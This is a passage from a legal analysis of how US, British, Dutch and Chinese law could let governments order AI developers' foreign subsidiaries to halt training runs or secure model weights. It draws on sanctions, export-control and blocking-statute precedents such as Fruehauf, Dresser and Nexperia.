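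The government can still put pressure on the parent company. In April 2020 President Trump told officials to use the act to obtain respirators from "any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate" of 3M, an American manufacturer. Four days later 3M and the administration announced a plan to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from the company's factory in China. No court had to decide whether the act applied to the foreign affiliates, because 3M cooperated and the Chinese authorities allowed the exports.

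As of 5 December 2026 the act is in force, but most of its powers expire on 11 December. They were due to expire on 30 September until a stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date. The bill became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

If Congress misses the date, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. The act lapsed this way in October and November 2025. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 would extend the act to 2031 but limit the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could then no longer use them whenever defence seems to require it.

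### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not depend on an emergency and has no expiry date. Under the Act, BIS controls "dual-use" items, which are civilian items that also have military or similar uses. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many AI sales fall within this definition and that Congress deliberately left agencies room to interpret it.

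The act's main provision directs the president to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether US or foreign persons carry them out. A re-export takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a foreign country. "Items" include goods, software and technology. Releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export.

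Congress named foreign persons in the act and covered transactions that can only happen overseas, so the presumption against extraterritoriality is little help to the UK subsidiary. The subsidiary can break US law, regardless of who owns it, by re-exporting a controlled American item from Norway. The act applies because of the item, so the subsidiary does not have to count as American.

The act separately authorizes controls on the activities of US persons "wherever located", but only for subjects such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military and intelligence services. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, some refugees and asylees, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. The definition leaves out foreign subsidiaries, but Congress expressly included those controlled by American companies in the act's provisions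 on foreign boycotts. A court would probably conclude that Congress deliberately left foreign subsidiaries out of the export-control definition.

BIS can require licences, refuse them, investigate and demand records. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same as under IEEPA. BIS can also ban an offender from handling American exports, which may deter a technology company more than a fine. But the act contains no general power to make someone use, delete or secure an item that is staying where it is.

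Before controlling an emerging technology, Congress also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail the last test. This is a reasonable objection to banning exports of a model whose equivalent anyone can download, but a much weaker one for an unreleased model with no foreign equal.

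### Export controls as a way to discipline developers

In October 2026 an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). By his account, the June 2026 directive put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model, meaning one whose safeguards users had got around.

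A company could object that Congress did not create export controls as a general punishment. The act's policy statement calls for controls only after full consideration of the economic impact, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. The company's objection is weak where foreigners could exploit a jailbroken model, since restricting their access addresses the danger directly. It would be strong if the government restricted a model's export because its developer had refused an unrelated request.

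Developers could also object on constitutional grounds. Officials may not use their regulatory powers to punish a company for its opinions, so a developer that came under controls after criticizing the government could allege retaliation. Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, but in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, which programmers read, so developers could not count on the same result.

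Such a case would be hard to win. Congress exempted the act from most of the procedural law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the act allows, but Cremean finds that courts usually defer to the government on exports. The company would also have to obey the order while it waited for a ruling, or risk criminal penalties. Losing foreign customers for a few months could cost an AI developer enough to make it give in, even if the order was unlawful.

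### The example order under the three statutes

| Command | IEEPA | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the training run | Possible if a foreign person has an interest in the property used | Arguable for computers in the United States | No direct power |
| Give no technical help | Possible, but open to challenge under the exemptions | No clear power | Clear for controlled technology going abroad or to foreign nationals |
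| Lock every copy of the weights | Possible for a copy with a foreign interest | No clear power | Can restrict transfers, but cannot order a holder to lock a copy |

The ban on technical help has the clearest legal basis, but BIS would first have to place the technology under export control, and the ban would not stop two American engineers in San Francisco from helping each other. To order the run stopped, the government would probably use IEEPA if the run is at the UK subsidiary, but it might have to rely on the untested allocation power if the run uses only the parent's own computers in California. The order to lock the weights depends mostly on IEEPA. For the copy in Norway, the government would be safest directing that order to the Delaware parent, which is certainly subject to US jurisdiction. None of the three statutes clearly lets the government give the order directly to the UK subsidiary.

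## Orders that reach foreign subsidiaries through the parent

A government without clear authority over a foreign subsidiary can often give orders to the subsidiary's owner instead. US sanctions rules on Cuba declare the subsidiary itself bound by US law, while those on Iran penalize the American parent for what the subsidiary does. Neither approach works unless the parent can make the subsidiary comply, which depends on company law in the country where the subsidiary is registered.

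### Binding the subsidiary: the Cuba rule

The Cuba sanctions apply to every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Section 515.329 of the Treasury's regulations, *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines the phrase. It covers much the same people and organizations as the usual definition of a US person, but adds any organization, "wherever organized or doing business", that US citizens, residents or organizations own or control.

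A Delaware company's British subsidiary therefore breaks US law if it sells goods to Cuba without a licence, even if no American works on the sale. The definition sets no minimum ownership percentage and does not explain what control means. A foreign company with a 40% American shareholder may have to guess whether it is covered.

A president could not use the 1917 act behind the Cuba sanctions to apply this rule to AI in peacetime, because Congress limited the act to wartime in 1977, while letting the existing Cuba programme continue. An AI order would need another basis, probably IEEPA. The Treasury used almost the same definition in regulations it issued under IEEPA during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981. The text is on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations.

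The precedent is weak, however, because it is only an agency's reading of the statute from decades before *Morrison* and *Abitron*. In 2024, American courts also stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes.

### Penalizing the parent: the Iran rule

Until 2012, American companies' foreign subsidiaries could trade with Iran as long as no US person took part. Congress closed this gap with section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, without changing the definition of "US person". According to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, the Iran programme became the only one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to extend most of its bans to all foreign companies that US persons own or control.

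The resulting regulation, section 560.215 in the eCFR, forbids these companies to deal "knowingly" with Iran's government, or with anyone under Iranian jurisdiction, if a US person could not lawfully make the same deal. A US person owns or controls a foreign company if any one of these is true:

- The US person holds "a 50 percent or greater equity interest by vote or value".
- The US person holds a majority of the seats on the board.
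- The US person "otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions" of the company.

On paper, the Iran rule binds the subsidiary as well. Its main innovation is that the Treasury can fine the American parent for the subsidiary's violation. The usual IEEPA limit on civil penalties applies, with its fixed amount raised to $377,700 for inflation. The subsidiary must have known what it was doing, or had reason to know, but the penalty clause does not require the parent to have known anything, so ignorance does not protect the parent. The Treasury can also collect the fine in the United States, without help from a foreign court.

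This special liability is only civil. To send one of the parent's executives to prison, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive took part wilfully.

The fine would need some adjustment for AI, because a training run on a company's own computers may not involve a transaction that officials can value, as a sale to Iran does. If they used the cost of the computing power, the limit of twice the transaction's value would allow a $600 million fine for a $300 million run. If they could not identify a transaction, the limit would be $377,700 per violation, a negligible sum for a leading developer.

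The timetable would not suit an emergency either. The Treasury gave foreign subsidiaries five months, until 8 March 2013, to wind down their Iranian business. A parent could also avoid the penalty by selling the subsidiary, or ceasing to do business with it, by 6 February 2013. That option made sense for Iran because Congress wanted American owners out of the trade. But if a parent sold its subsidiary during a dangerous training run, the new owner would control the run, and the United States might have no authority over that owner.

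### The duty to take "all reasonable steps"

The newer US outbound investment rule, part 850 of the Treasury's regulations, requires less of the parent and already applies to AI. Since 2 January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023 under IEEPA.

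The outbound investment rule also covers investments that US persons make through foreign companies. It calls such a company a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person is its parent. The main test, given in CustomsMobile's *Parent* (2024), is whether the US person holds, directly or indirectly, more than 50% of the company's voting interest or of the voting power of its board. The general partner of a partnership and the investment adviser of a pooled fund also count as parents.

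This definition is narrower than the one in the Iran rule. If an American and a British company each own half of a joint venture and appoint half of its board, the Iran rule covers the venture but the outbound rule does not. The outbound rule also has no general test for control by other means.

Under section 850.302, which CustomsMobile's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024) reprints, the parent must "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any transaction by the foreign company that would be illegal for a US person. The Treasury looks at what the parent has actually done, including:

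- whether it has a compliance agreement with the foreign company
- whether it has used its shareholder and governance rights
- whether the companies train staff and require internal reports
- whether they have written internal controls
- whether anyone tests or audits those controls

Under the softer duty, a parent that voted its shares and dismissed a director but still could not make its subsidiary comply would have a good defence. Under the Iran rule it would have none, although the Treasury might reduce the fine. The softer duty is fairer to the parent, but gives it less reason to keep trying once it has enough letters and board minutes to prove its efforts.

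The parent only has to notify the Treasury of its foreign company's less sensitive investments. The Treasury's final rule also forbids a US person to "knowingly direct" a transaction that the person knows would be illegal for an American. This ban mainly affects Americans who are officers or directors of foreign companies, including companies with no American owner. They can usually comply by staying out of the decision, and the company may then go ahead.

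A US person cannot avoid these duties by not investigating, because the Treasury also treats them as knowing what they could have found out through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry".

### Which AI work the investment rule covers

The current rule bans investment in Chinese developers of AI systems meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It also bans investment in Chinese developers of any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if the system is smaller but took more than 10^23 operations, or if its developer intends it for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

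The rule applies only to investment. Its thresholds identify the investments that worry the US government and are not safety limits on training. If the UK subsidiary of an American developer bought a stake in a Shanghai company that trained a model above the threshold, the American parent would have to try to prevent the purchase. The rule would not apply if the subsidiary trained an identical model in London with its own staff, however dangerous the model was.

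In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The law firm Steptoe says the act was largely intended to give the programme its own statutory basis, so that it no longer depended on an executive order. The act forms a new Title VIII of the Defense Production Act, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Title VIII should survive even if Congress misses the 11 December deadline for renewing the older powers, because the Defense Production Act's expiry clause does not list it.

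The COINS Act gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue final regulations, and the existing ones apply until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The Treasury published its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries, and supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology to the list of technologies.

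For AI, the proposal would replace the present thresholds with a ban on investing in companies from these countries that develop any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the ban would cover AI systems in general. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). American investors could therefore still own shares in large, publicly traded Chinese AI developers.

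It is hard to tell how well the programme works. In 2024 the Treasury used a deliberately high estimate of 318 notifications a year, but it received only about 100 in the first 21 months. Investors may have lost interest in Chinese technology, or some may not have reported. The Treasury is watching for unreported investments.

The programme is useful for AI safety mostly as a drafting model. A president could issue an order that replaced "transaction" with "training run" and otherwise kept the parent's duty almost word for word. Since the original programme rested on IEEPA alone, the government could argue that the statute already allows such a duty. The order would bind an American company, so it would also avoid the question of whether IEEPA covers British ones. But it would still need a foreign interest in some property, and no court has ruled on whether IEEPA supports the parent's duty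 in part 850.

### China's Order 837

China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted its own outbound investment regulation, Order 837, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, some observers linked the order to the case of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, although the official texts do not mention any company.

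Order 837 starts from territory rather than nationality. It binds "investors within the territory" of China, meaning companies, other organizations and resident individuals. Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) notes that these include foreign-owned companies set up in China. The order therefore binds an American developer's Shanghai subsidiary but apparently not a Chinese citizen who lives in London.

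China then uses its authority over these investors to control what they own abroad. The regulation covers direct and indirect ownership, control and management rights, including those an investor obtains through loans or guarantees. It also covers reinvestment abroad, so if a Chinese developer's Singapore company uses its local profits to buy a laboratory in France, officials in Beijing can treat the purchase as part of the parent's outbound investment.

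Article 15 provides for security reviews of foreign investments, and of later "transfers or disposals of related assets and interests", that may affect national security. The people and organizations involved must cooperate with the review and follow its result. Beijing could therefore block a developer from selling its foreign laboratory, whereas the American Iran rule encouraged parents to sell.

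Article 13 comes closer to controlling research. Investors may not transfer technology that China bans from export, and they need permission to transfer restricted technology. The article expressly includes transfers made by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders, or organizing training overseas. An engineer in Hangzhou who explains restricted technology to the Singapore subsidiary on a video call could cause a violation. The article does not restrict ordinary business trips or assistance with technology that is not on a control list.

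Investors who break the rules face fines of 0.1% to 1% of the investment, forced sales, and bans on new foreign investment for up to three years, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The highest fine on a $500 million investment would be $5 million, so the forced sale is the more serious threat. Officials can enforce all of these penalties against the investor in China.

Like its American counterpart, Order 837 contains no general power to stop a training run at a foreign subsidiary. One article addresses Chinese investors' foreign companies directly, but its instructions are limited to improving matters such as governance, compliance and workplace safety. The government has not yet set detailed procedures or thresholds for the security review. A Chinese parent might obey an informal request long before officials had to cite the order, but the order does not show how often that happens.

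### How the parent gets its way

Suppose a Delaware parent receives a lawful US order to stop a training run at its wholly owned British subsidiary. The parent could pass the order on in several ways, and it would probably start with the fastest and try the others only if it met resistance.

The parent must first decide to comply. Its chief executive can give many instructions without asking the board, but would probably want the board's support before abandoning an expensive training run. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, which can take a few hours. Otherwise they must meet, and company bylaws often require a day or two of notice. The directors may challenge the order in court, but Delaware law does not allow them to knowingly break the law for profit.

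The parent's managers can then call their colleagues in London. If the British engineers already take daily instructions from the head office, they could stop the run within minutes, and most cases would probably end there. But the engineers legally work for the subsidiary, and the parent's managers have no automatic authority over them, so a cautious British manager might ask the subsidiary's board first.

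The subsidiary's directors can usually meet by video the same day. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, they must use independent judgement and promote the success of their company for the benefit of its shareholders, and the parent is the only shareholder. They may well conclude that the subsidiary would be worse off if its parent were fined or lost its supply of chips. But they cannot approve something merely because the parent wants it, and they must refuse if it would break British law.

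The subsidiary's debts can complicate the directors' decision. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests when they know, or ought to know, that their company is insolvent or close to it. An AI subsidiary may owe large sums for computing power and have little income apart from its work for the group. If ending the run would leave it unable to pay, the directors could later face personal claims, and the parent could not waive the creditors' protection. The parent could solve the problem by guaranteeing the debts, though negotiating a guarantee might take days. A parent with enough cash could simply send the money.

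If the directors still refuse, the parent can vote its shares. Under the standard articles that many British private companies use, shareholders can direct the board by a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes. A sole shareholder can sign one the same day. The directors must follow it unless doing so would be unlawful.

The parent can also change the board. Many subsidiaries have articles that let the parent dismiss a director by written notice, with immediate effect. Without such a clause, the Companies Act requires a vote at a meeting, normally with 28 days' special notice, and the director has the right to be heard. The parent can often act faster by appointing extra directors by written resolution and letting them outvote the old ones. The new directors have the same legal duties, so changing the board overcomes directors' reluctance but does not remove a British legal ban.

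| Step at a wholly owned British subsidiary | Likely time | What could delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent decides to comply | Hours to two days | A court challenge to the US order |
| Managers instruct British staff | Minutes to hours | Staff ask for their own board's approval |
| Subsidiary's board agrees | Same day to several days | British law, or a risk of insolvency |
| Parent directs the board by special resolution | Same day | British law, or unusual articles |
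| Parent adds or replaces directors | Same day to about four weeks | Notice periods, or limits in the articles |

These times assume that the parent owns every share. Other owners can slow the process considerably. In Britain, a holder of more than 25% of the votes can block a special resolution, and even a small shareholder can ask a court for help if the majority runs the company unfairly. A judge can issue a temporary injunction within days, long before deciding who is right. In the 1965 *Fruehauf* case, a French court went further and put an administrator in charge of an American company's subsidiary.

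### The example group's two foreign companies

The first technique would probably cover both of the example group's foreign companies, the UK subsidiary through ownership and the Singapore venture through the parent's majority on its board. The UK subsidiary could still argue that IEEPA does not allow such an order, and the venture would have a stronger case because Americans may own less than half of it.

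The second technique would cover both companies too. The parent meets every test for the UK subsidiary. For the Singapore venture, it fails the 50% test for shares but passes the board tests in the Iran rule and the outbound investment rule if each director has one vote. The US government would do best to order the parent to take all reasonable steps to stop the run. The parent could probably stop a run at the UK subsidiary within a day or two if British law did not forbid it.

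In Singapore the parent's three directors have enough votes to stop the run but may not be free to use them, because directors there must act in the interests of the venture, even if a shareholder appointed them. They could vote to stop the run if they honestly believed that the venture would otherwise lose essential American chips or software, but not just to save the parent from a fine. Joint venture agreements also often require both sides to approve major decisions, which might include ending the venture's main project.

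The other owners hold 55% of the shares. If they voted together, they could remove the parent's directors by a simple majority, unless the venture's constitution protected the parent's right to appoint them. If it did, they would need 75% of the votes to change it, and the parent could block the change with its 45%. They could still ask a Singapore court to intervene on the ground that the parent was running the venture in its own interest. A parent in this position could show the Treasury that it had taken all reasonable steps, even though the training run continued.

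## When the host country forbids compliance

A parent company's voting control over a subsidiary is much less useful if the host state forbids the subsidiary to comply with the home state's order. French, Dutch and British authorities have resisted American orders in this way. The Netherlands has since acted against a Chinese owner, in a dispute that is still unresolved.

### Fruehauf's trailers

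In late 1964 Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker, agreed to sell the French truck manufacturer Berliet 60 trailers for about 1.8 million francs. Berliet intended to export them to China, which was then under an American embargo. American shareholders affiliated with Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held a majority of the French company, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. In January 1965 the US Treasury told the Detroit company to have the contract suspended.

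The parent company in Detroit was willing to obey, but Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to claim more than 5 million francs in damages. The French directors, a minority on the board, went to a local commercial court. In February the court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract.

The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May 1965 on company-law grounds, without addressing the limits of American jurisdiction. It reasoned that breaking the contract would have lost Fruehauf-France its best export customer, perhaps ruined the company, and put more than 600 people out of work. The court therefore found that the majority was using its votes against the company's interests. The Treasury dropped the matter because it considered that the Detroit company no longer controlled its subsidiary.

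The ruling also helped the American parent, because nobody could now blame it for the sale. But the case depended on French directors and shareholders who wanted to resist. A wholly owned subsidiary has no minority shareholders, and the parent may have chosen every director.

### The Soviet pipeline

The largest dispute of this kind began in December 1981, when Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and embargoed American equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the embargo to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, including contracts they had already signed. The Commerce Department counted about 7 subsidiaries and 13 licensees, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow 1983).

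European governments had condemned the crackdown and promised in January not to undermine American sanctions, but they would not give up the pipeline. Europe was in recession, and one Italian company alone had a contract worth $700 million.

Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries, was building 21 compressors for the pipeline and had the earliest delivery date. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services and ordered it to deliver. Both companies sued in Washington the same day to prevent American penalties (*Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge*, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982). Three days later French police supervised the loading of three compressors onto a Soviet ship.

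The Commerce Department began its response two hours after the ship sailed. By the end of the day it had barred Dresser France from receiving any American exports, according to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984). The parent also cut the French company off from a computer in Pittsburgh that held its technical data. Twelve days later the department narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment. American officials worried that equally broad orders would ruin John Brown, a struggling British turbine maker, and embarrass Prime Minister Thatcher.

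The Commerce Secretary expected Dresser France and three other European companies to lose between $75 million and $600 million each in sales over three years, and American companies to lose about $600 million. Two requests for an injunction failed, but the judges did not decide whether the United States had jurisdiction over Dresser France.

They never had to, because Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November. He announced a "substantial agreement" with the allies to limit credit to the Soviet Union and new purchases of its gas. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said that France was not a party to it. The extended embargo had lasted less than five months and had not stopped the shipment of the compressors.

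### The Sensor judgment

The district court in The Hague did rule on jurisdiction, in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (17 September 1982). Sensor, a Dutch company with a Texan ultimate parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations, bound for the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the June embargo, and the buyer asked the court for an urgent order.

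Dutch law governed the contract, but Dutch courts could give priority to another country's mandatory rules if the contract had a close enough connection to that country. The judge would not give priority to a rule that exceeded the limits of international law, and so examined the grounds on which the United States might defend the embargo.

The judge found that Sensor was Dutch because it existed under Dutch law and had both its registered office and its actual place of business in the Netherlands. The United States had also accepted this test in a treaty of friendship and commerce with the Netherlands, in force since 5 December 1957, which provided that companies formed under the law of either country "shall be deemed companies thereof".

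The US Supreme Court had used similar reasoning three months earlier in *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano*, when it held that a Japanese company's New York subsidiary was an American company and had to obey American civil rights law. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Sensor was American. But Britain has no comparable modern treaty with the United States, so a British judge would have to reach the same conclusion without one.

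The judge accepted that the protective principle covers threats to a state's security or creditworthiness, but found that the embargo's foreign policy purpose was not enough. The judge also could not see how a non-American exporter's sale of goods from outside the United States to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects on American territory. The court ordered Sensor to deliver.

An order to stop a dangerous training run would have a stronger basis under the protective principle. If American officials could show that the model might soon help someone attack the US power grid, a court following *Sensor* could accept that American security was at stake, though the finding on nationality would not change.

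### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Invoking the act allowed the minister to block such transfers while ordinary production continued.

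Members of Nexperia's board separately went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. On 7 October it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owned those shares but could no longer vote them. It kept the remaining share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

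China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the managers there stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. This was serious because a plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). In November 2025 the minister suspended the order as a goodwill gesture while China let supplies resume.

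The court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation, citing a mishandled conflict of interest and signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. The minister's order played no part in the decision, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

In July the two governments agreed to encourage talks between the companies (Wang, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, 2026). Wingtech nevertheless sued in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). A Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). By late October, Nexperia's headquarters had still not received a substantive answer to its requests for the Chinese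 subsidiaries' financial data. Nexperia then sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands, estimating its losses at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in Dongguan, including a demand for all of Nexperia's shares free of charge. Wingtech must also let the court's appointees look for new investors. Most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's summary of Wingtech's filing (*Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

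The Netherlands controls the votes in the Dutch company, while China and Wingtech control the Chinese factories. A parent that owns its foreign subsidiary's shares can still be unable to run it once local managers, courts and officials oppose the parent. An AI subsidiary that already had the model and enough computing power might need even less from its parent than a chip factory that depends on imported wafers.

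### The argument over orders to parents

In the Dresser case, the US government told the court to look at "substance over mere formality". A Texas company owned Dresser France, and one of the group's executives had the authority to decide whether the French company obeyed the requisition. According to the government, that executive chose to disregard the American controls. The argument is that if a company can direct its subsidiary for business reasons, its home state can require it to do so for public safety.

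The European Community protested in August 1982 that the embargo violated international law. It cited *Barcelona Traction* on the nationality of companies and denied that goods or technology keep American nationality when they go abroad. On this view, an order to the parent is a disguised order to the subsidiary. French or British voters would have no say in a rule that governed work in their own country.

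American lawyers moved some way towards the European position. A 1981 draft of the Restatement (Third) would have recognized US jurisdiction over foreign companies "substantially owned or controlled by nationals of the United States". But under section 414 of the final version, published in 1987, a state may not ordinarily regulate a foreign company on the basis that the state's nationals own or control it.

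Section 414 then makes exceptions. A state may direct a parent on matters such as uniform accounting, disclosure to investors and consolidated tax returns. In exceptional cases it may go further and direct the parent or even the subsidiary. The relevant factors include:

- whether the rule is essential to a programme that serves a major national interest
- whether the programme can work only if it also covers foreign subsidiaries
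- whether the rule conflicts with the law or policy of the host state

A state needs a stronger justification for ordering the subsidiary than for ordering the parent. The first two factors would favour an emergency AI order, because developers could easily avoid a ban that covered only American data centres by training abroad. The third factor would depend on the host country.

Andreas Lowenfeld, an American professor who helped draft these sections, was later rapporteur on multinational enterprises for the Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers. His work led to a resolution that the Institut adopted in Lisbon in 1995. Under the resolution, the companies in a group are generally separate, but a state may sometimes hold the controlling company liable for another group company's obligations. This gives some support to fining a parent, but much less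 to ordering a subsidiary to break the law of the country where it operates.

The American position is reasonable as long as the host state says nothing about compliance. The parent company is in the United States, the order concerns its own conduct, and the host has allowed foreigners to own the subsidiary. Once the host forbids compliance, the European objection is stronger. Under section 441 of the same Restatement, a state generally may not require someone to do something in another country that is illegal there.

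### Blocking laws

A blocking law is a host-state law that forbids compliance with certain foreign orders. Britain's main one is the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed after disputes over American competition law. It covers foreign measures for "regulating or controlling international trade" that apply to acts outside the foreign state by people who do business in Britain. If ministers think such a measure threatens Britain's trading interests, they can forbid those people to comply, and anyone who disobeys can be fined.

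In August 1982, ministers used the act to direct four companies, including John Brown, not to comply with the pipeline embargo. John Brown then exported six turbines containing American rotors, and the Commerce Department imposed a denial order on it as well.

The European Union's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. An American developer's French subsidiary counts as an EU company, but a French branch does not. Companies can recover damages from those who cause them loss by applying the listed laws. They can also ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm them.

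In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's highest court held that the statute's ban on compliance applies even when no American official has ordered a company to comply. Telekom, a German company whose group earned about half its revenue in the United States, had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch shortly after the United States renewed sanctions on the bank. Under the ruling, a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it must prove otherwise.

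The court also said that a judge may cancel the termination only if the consequences for Telekom would not be disproportionate, and should take into account whether Telekom had asked the Commission for permission. European companies can therefore sometimes comply, but they cannot simply hide their reason for terminating.

An AI order issued under IEEPA or the EAR would not automatically fall under the EU blocking statute, because the statute's annex does not list either one as a whole. The Commission can add a law, but the European Parliament and the Council normally have two months to object. In 2018 the Commission adopted its additions on Iran in June and they took effect in August, and a training run could finish in that time. Britain kept its own version of the statute after leaving the EU, but its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 is faster because ministers need only make an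 order and issue a direction.

China's 2021 blocking rules covered only foreign measures that interfered with Chinese companies' trade with third countries. State Council Decree 835, published on 13 April 2026, has no such limit, according to CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). The decree could therefore cover an American order to stop work at a developer's laboratory in Shanghai.

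Under the decree, officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by considering whether the conduct has an appropriate link with the foreign state. If they announce that the measure is improper, nobody may carry it out without permission. A company that complies anyway can face a damages claim from any Chinese company or citizen it harms. Officials can also send the company a prohibition order, and violating the order can lead to fines, trade restrictions and limits on transferring data or leaving the country.

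The decree also creates a "Malicious Entity List" for foreigners who promote or help carry out such measures. China can freeze their assets and refuse them visas, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. CTILS expects the list to be used mainly against politicians, scholars and political organizations. But the decree also affirms China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China, which is close to what the United States claims.

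On 2 May 2026 the Chinese Commerce Ministry, relying partly on the 2021 rules, issued a blocking order against American sanctions on five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The order forbids Chinese companies and citizens to recognize, enforce or comply with those sanctions. Banks that do business in both countries must now choose which country's penalties to risk.

### Foreign compulsion as a defence in US courts

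A company facing conflicting demands from two states may argue in an American court that a foreign government left it no choice. This defence succeeded in the 1970 competition case *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo*, where the court refused to hold oil companies liable for obeying a Venezuelan order not to supply a particular buyer.

The company has to show real compulsion, usually a threat of severe penalties for conduct on the foreign state's territory. It must also have acted in good faith. In the Dresser case, the US government argued that the French company had encouraged the requisition and had not tried to get out of it. An AI developer that quietly asked British ministers to forbid compliance would face the same objection.

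Blocking laws often fail as a defence because they do not require the conduct that broke American law. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), prosecutors charged executives of a Pennsylvania company over sales of water-purification materials to Cuba through Canada and Britain. The defendants cited those countries' blocking laws, but the judge rejected the defence because the laws forbade complying with the embargo and did not require anyone to sell to Cuba.

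A foreign order to act is more persuasive than a ban on complying with American law. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because it found that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices. France's requisition of Dresser's compressors was also an order to act. A developer would therefore be safer with a British order to keep training than with a British ban on compliance.

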